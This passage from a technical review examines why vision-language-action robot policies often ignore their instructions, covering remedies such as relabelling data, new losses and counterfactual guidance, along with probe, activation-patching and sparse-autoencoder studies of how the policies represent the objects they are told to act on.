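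The method needs little human labour but many calls to a large model, which produced 500,000 instructions for 60,000 recordings of the arm. The labels are also rough. Human judges accepted 70% of the alternative instructions and 60% of the descriptions of what the robot had done, most often objecting to how the label related the movement to the surroundings. The derivation doesn't account for such mistakes, because I(a; ℓ | v) measures only whether instructions and movements are statistically related, not whether the instructions are true. The alternative endings also come without new camera images, which may be why the robot often failed to resume its task after avoiding a person. When someone walked in front of it in a hallway, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and 43% at night.

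Hou and Zhao added real alternatives by scripting demonstrations of new tasks in the same scenes. Training π0.5 on one new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, but the model could achieve this by memorising a second movement. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%. When they mixed the same five with all 40 original tasks, success was only 4%.

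Hou and Zhao take this as a sign that the model lacks the capacity to learn varied instructions. A simpler explanation is that the policy practised each demonstration about a seventh as often, because the larger mixture had about 2,000 demonstrations instead of 300 and training lasted equally long. They also trained on a single graphics card and updated only a small set of added weights. Their results still show that a policy can fail to learn from a few alternatives mixed into a large dataset, which is how a developer would normally add them.

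### More specific instructions for the same actions

Sometimes the demonstrations vary but their labels don't. In the recordings for *YUBI-STAG* (Tateno, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026), people put three of six differently coloured socks into bins, and every recording carried roughly the same label, to pick up socks at random and put them in the box. H(a | v) is large because the scene doesn't reveal which sock comes next, but H(ℓ | v) is zero because the instruction doesn't specify the sock either.

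Their remedy labels each action separately. One network detects when each gripper touches an object and outlines that object. A vision-language model then describes the action, including the sock's colour, the gripper and the bin. If all six colours are equally likely, naming the colour alone can give the instruction up to ln 6, or 1.79 nats, of information. Unlike CAST, this method adds no new movements.

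The developers compared two policies that differed only in these labels.

| What the robot had to get right | Original labels | Action labels |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of the sock | 46.4% | 82.9% |
| A place to the left of, to the right of or between other socks | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| A sock by position, such as "second from the left" | 12.5% | 41.7% |

During training, people had always filled the bins from left to right. When the instructions kept to that order, both policies chose the correct bin in every completed trial. With two new orders, the policy with the original labels dropped to 53.3%, while Tateno and colleagues report that the other policy largely kept its accuracy. The fixed order made the word for the bin nearly redundant in training, so by the derivation, learning the word would have helped little. The second policy seems to have learned it anyway, perhaps because it had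 to attend to the rest of the sentence.

This comparison shows that detailed labels help, which is unsurprising because the other policy's labels never mentioned colours or bins. The robot also learns the labels' errors. It confused red, orange and yellow socks, as the automatic labels did, and sometimes reversed left and right. In a separate check against human annotations, the labelling system described an object's location relative to others correctly only 55.9% of the time. It needs about 154 requests to the model for each recording of less than a minute, though a smaller model trained on its output needs about 34.

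### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

LangForce leaves the data alone and changes the loss. Besides imitating the demonstrations, the policy should maximise

ln [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = ln p(ℓ | a, v) − ln p(ℓ | v)

The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the movement. If "move the cup" and "move the bowl" are equally common in a scene, the chance of guessing correctly before seeing the movement is ½. A movement towards the cup raises that chance to 1, which gives a value of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the policy would make the same movement under either instruction, the chance stays at ½ and the value is 0.

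Averaged over the data, though, this quantity is again I(a; ℓ | v), which can't exceed H(ℓ | v). If the scene has only one instruction, p(ℓ | v) is already 1, and no movement can make the instruction more probable. The new loss can therefore make better use of alternative instructions in the data, but in principle it can't replace them.

The actual program is further from the formula. It adds 64 learned tokens that summarise the action, and trains them to help predict the instruction. In the branch of the network that makes this prediction, the tokens receive the image but not the instruction, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the image. The benefit may come partly from something else, such as regular training in predicting words. That would fit Lian and colleagues' observation that their policy kept the ability to hold a text conversation, while the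 ordinary policy lost it.

The method clearly improves success rates. Average success on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks unlike the training data, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, compared with 57.5% when the extra tokens were added without the new loss. On RoboCasa it rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. These scores mix instruction following with skill at handling objects. A test on a real arm measures instruction following more directly, because the training data had 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. Success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 attempts, although the counts don't show how many failures involved the wrong vegetable. With a block in red, a colour missing from the robot's demonstrations, success rose from 2 to only 9 of 30 attempts. The method slows training slightly but doesn't add to the running time.

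### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance, which Fang and colleagues propose, does nothing about the training incentive. It assumes that the policy has learned to respond to the instruction, but too weakly. At each step, the robot computes one action with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a(without) + ω · [a(with) − a(without)]

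Setting ω to 1 leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose the usual object lies at 0 cm along the edge of the table and the named one at 10 cm. The arm aims for 0 cm without the instruction and 4 cm with it. Raising ω to 1.5 moves the aim to 6 cm, 2.5 moves it to the named object at 10 cm, and 3 overshoots to 12 cm. In the experiments, too much guidance also made the arm less accurate. If the predictions with and without the instruction are the same, changing ω has no effect.

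The prediction without the instruction can come from the same policy with it left out, or from a second policy trained only on images. The table gives the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| Version | Touches the named object | Does what it was told | Does the usual task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same policy | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance, second policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

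Even the best version did the wrong task more often than the right one. Guidance stopped the robot from completing the usual task in about 25% of attempts, but success rose by only 8.5 percentage points, so the robot often completed neither task. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to instructions without guidance, raised its success rate from 0.4% to 2.1%.

On a real arm, guidance with a second policy raised success by 17.2 points on average, but it did poorly when instructions identified an object by its position. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one demonstration for each of the other two. When told to take the left cup, the policy went for the middle one in eight of ten trials without guidance and in seven of ten with it.

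Guidance increases the time for each prediction from 80 to about 130 milliseconds, and the second policy nearly doubles memory use. A standard way to save that memory is to train one network both with and without instructions by randomly leaving them out. Training π0.5 this way reduced the share of attempts in which it touched the named object from 39.3% to 9.5% on the suite with background objects. Leaving out the instructions gives the network direct practice at choosing an action from the scene.

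A few extra demonstrations can help as much as guidance. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of the less practised tasks on the real arm, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations per task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative, compared with 20 of the usual task, raised success from 3 to 22 out of 40. The samples are small, but demonstrating each alternative twice looks like the better first step for a developer who knows which alternatives matter.

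### Does broad training solve the problem?

LIBERO-CF and LangGap test policies after fine-tuning on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes. A developer of general-purpose robots could object that the fine-tuning causes the failure to follow instructions, and that a policy with broad enough training would follow them without fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a cup with a real robot arm, then asked it to pick up a Rubik's cube or a toy basketball, neither of which had appeared in the fine-tuning. It succeeded in 50% of trials with the cube and 60% with the basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, it went for the cup instead. The model had apparently learned to pick up other objects in its earlier, broader training, and 20 demonstrations with the cup were enough to interfere with that skill.

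Physical Intelligence makes a stronger claim for a later model, π0.7. The title of the company's paper (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "steerable" generalist with "emergent capabilities", which is the developer's own assessment. "Steerable" could mean that a robot responds to more detailed commands, that it can do new tasks in new places, or that it will do an unusual task in a place where it has always done another. Only the third tests whether the robot follows the scene instead of the instruction. LIBERO-CF and LangGap test this, but they include π0.5 and not π0.7.

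Training on a wider range of scenes could help in a way the derivation doesn't capture. With enough scenes, "go to the named object" may be easier to learn than a separate movement for each scene, just as Hill's agent learned "not" when trained with a hundred objects but failed to with six. But adding scenes doesn't raise H(ℓ | v) if each new scene still comes with one instruction. Tateno and colleagues' policy trained with the original labels had first learned from 8,434 hours of recordings, but it always used its right gripper when they told it to use its left.

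## Looking for the instructed object inside a robot policy

If a robot uses its right gripper when told to use its left, its policy may have lost the information that the instruction said "left", or it may have kept that information but not used it to choose the action. The movement is the same in both cases, so researchers have begun to examine the internal states of robot policies. They mostly use three methods. Linear probes read information out of a state, activation patching replaces a state and measures the effect, and sparse autoencoders break a state into parts that may be easier to interpret.

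### Linear probes and control tasks

Suppose a researcher records a policy's state h, a long list of numbers, while the policy receives instructions that name different objects. For each object k, a linear probe computes

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

and picks the object with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w(k) and b(k) and leaves the policy alone. If the probe also works on examples that it hasn't seen, then h contains enough information to identify the target object with simple weighted sums.

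Some of the probe's accuracy may come from memorisation, however. In π0.5's vision-language part, each token's state has 2,048 numbers, and with that many weights a probe can fit a few dozen training examples whatever their labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label, such as 3 for "milk" and 7 for "butter", and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control task may have done little more than memorise words. If it scores only 40% on the control task, the 97% is much better evidence of what the state encodes.

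Even a very selective probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

### Policies that keep going for the old target

Jiang and colleagues combined probes with a target replacement test. In each LIBERO-Object scene, they changed the instruction, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", to name another object on the table. The arm could reach all of these objects, and each had appeared in the training data. They repeated the test in six scenes with a real arm. The results table includes two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. "Went for" means that the arm clearly approached an object or tried to handle it.

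| Setting | Policy | Went for the original target | Went for the named object | Completed the old task | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
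| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

All four policies nearly always went for the original target. The world-action models did no better than the others, so learning to predict future images didn't teach them to follow the name. In simulation, the policies may have learned to choose the target from the scene rather than the instruction, since each LIBERO-Object scene comes with a single instruction in training.

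The policies did respond to language, though. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the nouns with random ones, or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence such as "Please inspect the rusty banana carefully". This table shows how often each policy still completed the original LIBERO-Object task.

| Policy | Usual instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence | Another visible object named |
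|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | 100.0% | 92.6% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 83.4% | 49.2% | 84.4% |

π0.5 completed the old task 27 percentage points less often when the new name belonged to an object on the table than when the nouns were random. It must have registered something about that name, even though it rarely picked the object up. The other three policies did about as well with the name of a visible object as with random nouns, so for them there is little sign that it mattered whether the name fitted anything in view.

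On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't give the task away, a random sentence reduced every policy's success to between 4% and 12%.

To see where instructions take effect, Jiang and colleagues used an "action lens". A policy normally converts the state of its last layer into an action. The action lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, giving a rough idea of the action the network is preparing. They measured how far this action shifted when the instruction changed, using one successful run per policy. Names of absent objects generally shifted it least, names of other visible objects shifted it more, and random sentences shifted it most. The measure doesn't record the direction of the shift, so a shift towards the named object and an equal shift away from it would get the same value.

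### A stored word or a represented object?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies still encode the new target, and their main evidence is the probes. They averaged the states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 over all the instruction tokens, for 60 combinations of scene and target in simulation (ten scenes with six targets each) and 36 with the real arm. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning.

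But those tokens contain the object's name, which is the only part of the sentence that differs across the 60 instructions. Suppose we average the word vectors of "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" before the network has processed them, and do the same for "butter". The other nine words are identical, so any difference between the two averages comes from "milk" and "butter". A probe could learn to tell such averages apart without any processing by the policy. Each name also occurs in six scenes, so a held-out example would usually contain a name that was already in the probe's training data.

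Jiang and colleagues report no control task, but one probably wouldn't have helped here. A probe that can tell ten names apart can also learn random labels for them. It would score close to 100% on both tasks, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, would be close to zero.

The high accuracy does show that the policy still retains the word at the layers the probes read. This is a modest achievement, since someone can repeat an order perfectly in a language they don't speak without knowing what to fetch. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't establish that the policy has connected the name to the right object in view, but readers can easily take "target encoding" to mean more than a stored word.

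Their other probe identified the scene almost perfectly from the same instruction tokens. With the real arm, all six scenes used the same six instructions, so the words alone couldn't reveal the scene, and information from the camera must have reached those tokens. However, a state can encode "milk" and "scene 3" without encoding which object in scene 3 is the milk.

A better probe would predict something that the words of the instruction don't reveal. One could put the objects in random places before each trial and train the probe to predict where the named object is, since the word "milk" is the same wherever the milk stands. One should also train a second probe to predict the position of an object that the instruction doesn't name. If it is equally accurate, the state encodes where the objects are but may not mark which one is the target. Another option is to train a probe on names and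 test it on descriptions such as "the carton next to the ketchup", where a probe that relies only on words would predict "ketchup".

An intervention could also show whether the policy uses the information. Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags inside a language model to see whether its answers changed. With a robot, one could record the states from a run in which the instruction names the milk, move the milk, and copy those states into a run in which the instruction names the ketchup. There are three informative outcomes:

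- The arm goes to the milk's new place, so the copied states pick out the milk and the policy uses them to find it.
- The arm goes to the milk's old place, so the copied states specify a location or a movement.
- The arm goes to the ketchup, so the copied states don't control which object the policy selects.

### How fine-tuning reorganises the states

Jiang and colleagues also looked into why the name has so little effect. For each token involved in generating the action, they added up what attention brought in from each input token across all layers and heads, then compared the sizes of these contributions.

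| Policy | Instruction's share on LIBERO | On RoboTwin 2.0 | On the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

(RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulator for robots with two arms.) Jiang and colleagues call the instruction's contribution relatively weak because it is smaller than that of the images or the robot's own state. But the comparison favours the images, because a camera image takes up hundreds of tokens in π0.5 and a short instruction only a dozen or so. Choosing one of six objects also requires little information. The size of the instruction's contribution also explains behaviour poorly. For GR00T, it was lower on the real arm than on LIBERO, yet GR00T went for the named object slightly more often on the real arm.

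In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the tokens for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce. One would expect this if the policy had failed to connect the new name to the new object. But this is only one example, and attention maps don't show what caused the movement.

Before π0.5 was fine-tuned on the LIBERO tasks, its instruction states clustered by target, so the states for "milk" lay close together whatever the scene. After fine-tuning, the states in the early layer still clustered by target, but those in the middle layers clustered by scene. In the last layers, the states were more spread out but still partly clustered by target.

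To put numbers on this, Jiang and colleagues split the states from before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation scene and target could explain. Write R²(S) for the share that the scene explains, R²(T) for the share that the target explains, and R²(ST) for the share that both explain together. The contributions that belong to only one of them are

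U(scene) = R²(ST) − R²(T)

U(target) = R²(ST) − R²(S)

If the scene explains 70% of a component's variation, the target 15% and both together 85%, then U(scene) is 0.70 and U(target) is 0.15. In every layer the researchers analysed from the second onwards, all 12 components moved towards the scene and away from the target.

By the two-sided criterion, this is a change for the worse, because the states came to vary more with the look of the scene and less with the target. A small part of the state could still represent the target. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the reorganisation causes the failures, and testing that would require intervening on the states.

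### Activation patching

Activation patching is such an intervention. It needs a clean run, with the original instruction, and a corrupted run, in which the researcher has changed the instruction. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, but inserts the clean run's state at one layer ℓ. The effect of that layer is

AcP(ℓ) = M(a(ℓ) ← a(ℓ, clean)) − M(a(ℓ, corrupted))

where M is some measure of the output. The first term is its value after the replacement and the second its value without it. If the replacement changes M a lot, the state at that layer contains something that affects the output and that depends on the instruction.

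Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used this method on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They patched each policy's action expert, the part of the network that generates a movement by starting with random numbers and correcting them step by step. M was the squared error between the policy's correction and the one that leads to the movement a person had demonstrated. They tested both policies on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's ten long tasks.

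Patching every layer separately takes a long time, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a quicker estimate, attribution patching:

AP(ℓ) ≈ (a(ℓ, clean) − a(ℓ, corrupted)) · ∇M

The last factor is the slope of M at the corrupted state. The estimate extends M in a straight line from there, so it can be badly wrong. Suppose M = (a − 1)², where a is 0 in the corrupted state and 3 in the clean state. Patching raises M from 1 to 4, so the true effect is +3. The slope at 0 is −2, so attribution patching gives 3 × (−2) = −6.

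Something like this happened with π0.5, where the correlation between the estimates and the results of real patching was 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T N1.7. When the researchers reversed directions in the instruction, the estimates for several of π0.5's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while real patching had a clearly negative effect. A negative value means that the state from the original instruction reduced the error, as one would expect if the direction mattered. So for π0.5, the results from the few layers that the researchers actually patched are better evidence than the estimates for all of them.

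Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, replaced words with more general ones ("apple" with "fruit"), reversed directions ("left" with "right"), named objects that appear in no LIBERO scene, or removed the instruction.

Reversing directions in the instruction had some of the strongest effects in both policies, mainly in the early layers. Naming an absent object had weak effects. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object made about as little difference as replacing it with a synonym. This is worrying because a synonym leaves the required movement unchanged, while an absent object makes the task impossible. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns.

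### Influence without control

Jiang and colleagues found that policies rarely act on a changed target, while Wulff and Cangelosi found that a single reversed word can strongly affect the action. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things.

M is the distance from the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right plate, M will be large whether the policy correctly aims for the right plate or mistakenly aims for the floor. Wulff and Cangelosi say their results show whether language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly. They didn't have the policies carry out the changed instructions.

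A word can also influence the robot's action without changing which object it picks up. If the word "milk" makes the arm aim two centimetres to one side of the ketchup, the arm has responded to the word, but it may still close its gripper on the ketchup. Using their action lens, Jiang and colleagues found such shifts in the same kind of run as those where the arm went for the old target.

Naming an absent object had little effect in both studies. In an instruction about "the left plate", reversing the direction picks out another plate on the table, whereas the name of an absent object picks out nothing. The strong effect of reversing directions could therefore come from naming a real alternative rather than from anything special about "left" and "right". A fair comparison would test reversing the direction against naming another visible object in the same scene. Only some of the ten tasks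 mention a direction, so the result may also depend on a few particular scenes.

Wulff and Cangelosi's results call for caution about the reorganisation after fine-tuning. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the action but hardly changed the overall similarity of the states. A small part of a state can evidently have a large effect, so the target could still have considerable influence in π0.5 even though it explains little of the variation in the model's states.

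### Injecting a whole recording

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended patching from single predictions to entire attempts. They recorded a policy's states during task A, then overwrote its states with the recording, moment by moment, while it was in scene B with the instruction for task B. The arm should reach for the cup wherever it is in the new scene if the states represent "pick up the cup", but repeat its earlier path if they represent a path.

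π0.5 repeated the path from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts and completed task B in only 2.6%. Random vectors of the same length disrupted the policy but didn't make it perform task A, so the effect came from the content of the recording. Two other policies, GR00T N1.5 and the small SmolVLA, followed task A only slightly more often than task B, at 57.0% and 52.1%. The intervention replaced only part of what each SmolVLA layer passes on, which may be one reason for its lower figure.

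The researchers repeated the experiment on a real robot arm, a UR10e. They injected the states for stacking blocks while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the arm went for the blocks in all 26 attempts. With the two tasks swapped, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. Without the injection, it never switched objects in either direction. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been when the states were recorded. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old location and closed its gripper on air or whatever else was there.

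Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn movements tied to fixed places in the workspace, and that the scene determines which movement the policy uses. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because they injected the recording into the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, at every position that produces an action. Little happens after those layers except the final conversion into movements, so replacing their states is close to replaying a recording of the arm's commands. Even a robot that understood cups perfectly would repeat the old path under this injection. Without the injection, the same policy went to the moved object, so some earlier part of the network must have tracked the object well enough to guide the arm there.

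The states in the vision-language part of a policy are a better place to look for a represented object. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of attempts with no instruction. Injecting vision-language states recorded with the correct instruction raised success to 80%. In four of five policies, an edit at the positions of the instruction could restore the right goal without any instruction, while random edits and edits for the wrong task couldn't. These states clearly influence what the robot does, but if the objects are where they usually are, the robot would succeed whether the states represented the object, its usual place or the whole task. Moving the object before injecting states into this earlier part of the network would distinguish those possibilities.

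Grant and colleagues' tests with changed instructions fit the pattern from other studies. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 attempts. On LIBERO-Object, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts without an instruction, π0.5 in 31.6% and SmolVLA in none of 500. Grant and colleagues' summary, that language becomes necessary only when vision is ambiguous, therefore oversimplifies their results. SmolVLA needed an instruction, but this doesn't show that it understood one.

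They also trained probes that classified the kind of instruction a policy had received, such as normal, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. They take this as a sign that grounding is intact and that the problem lies in the later part that generates actions. This goes too far for the same reason as before. Empty and negated instructions differ in their words, so a probe can distinguish them even if the policy hasn't connected any of those words to an object.

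### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for what the researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of parts, or features, from a large number of recorded states. It approximates each state as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each dᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature and zᵢ is how active that feature is. The list has thousands of features in many cases, but only a few can be active at once, 64 in Grant and colleagues' version. Ideally, one feature would be active whenever the cup is the target object and another whenever the gripper closes. Nothing in the training guarantees this, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

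The approximation can also leave out information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the states in a middle layer of OpenVLA, the older model that OpenVLA-OFT builds on, with an approximation that captured 99.9% of their variation. The policy's success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of an action from a fixed set of values, so small errors can lead it to choose a wrong value and then accumulate. The substitution hardly affected π0.5, which produces continuous movements.

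Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five policies and found features for 79 concepts, covering motions, objects and spatial relations. To find a feature for a concept, they compared feature activity in tasks that involve the concept with activity in tasks that don't. This comparison can't separate an object from whatever else its tasks have in common. If the tasks with a bowl also share a table, a position or a type of grasp, a feature for any of these will look like a feature for bowls. They report that some of the features they identified encode general movements. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the policy, so the information is probably spread over several features.

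### Features for movements and features for objects

Jin and colleagues started from the robot's movements instead of a list of concepts. Their method has four steps:

- It trains the sparse autoencoders on states from recorded attempts.
- It finds the key moments in each attempt, using the smallest set of points that, joined by straight lines, stays close to the gripper's real path.
- Within each task, it groups key moments that look alike, have a similar arm position and occur at a similar stage. The groups tend to match phases such as approaching, grasping, carrying and releasing.
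- It ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at these moments, then switches off the top ones individually and lets the robot try the task.

The table compares these event-based features with the most active features and with randomly chosen ones. Each figure is the success rate after switching off one feature, averaged over the features tested.

| Where | No change | Event-based feature | Most active feature | Random feature |
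|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, timing helped identify which features matter. In π0.5's action expert, timing added little, because switching off any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from working. Losing one feature barely affected the vision-language part.

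A feature for a particular target object should matter most in tasks with that target. Jin and colleagues checked whether switching off their features hurt the task for which they had chosen them more than other tasks, and the losses were nearly identical. The features seem to belong to movements that many tasks share. Amplifying one feature in π0.5's action expert, for instance, made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still completed all 30 attempts. (That feature came from the random sample, not from the ranking.)

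The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot to approach either red or yellow chips, varying the layout so that the policy couldn't succeed by repeating one path. Suppressing certain features in a late layer kept the gripper further from the chips named in the instruction. Those features could encode the chips' colour, or they could drive the arm to approach any object. To show that a feature stands for the red chips, the researchers would need to use it to send the arm to the red chips when the instruction asks for yellow, and they say such reliable control is still future work. Their method would also miss many features that stand for objects, because it finds features using the gripper's path, which needn't change when the object does.

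Grant and colleagues mention two studies whose results are better candidates for a represented object than anything tied to a phase of movement. Swann and colleagues used features of π0.5 to influence which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction, and Buurmeijer and colleagues changed its choice with a linear method. But as Grant and colleagues point out, objects tend to appear in their usual locations during training, so a feature that sends the arm to the cup may represent the cup's usual location instead of the cup.

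Even a feature that follows the cup around the table might represent the cup without specifying its role. A feature for the cup as target object should be active when the instruction is "put the cup to the left of the bowl" and inactive when it is "put the bowl to the left of the cup". A feature for cups in general would be active both times. Grant and colleagues' way of choosing features can't distinguish between these two kinds of feature, because both tasks involve a cup, and Jin and colleagues' method uses only the timing of changes in a feature's activity. The features in these two studies may therefore help describe how a robot moves or which task it is doing, but neither study has identified one that represents an object in a particular role.
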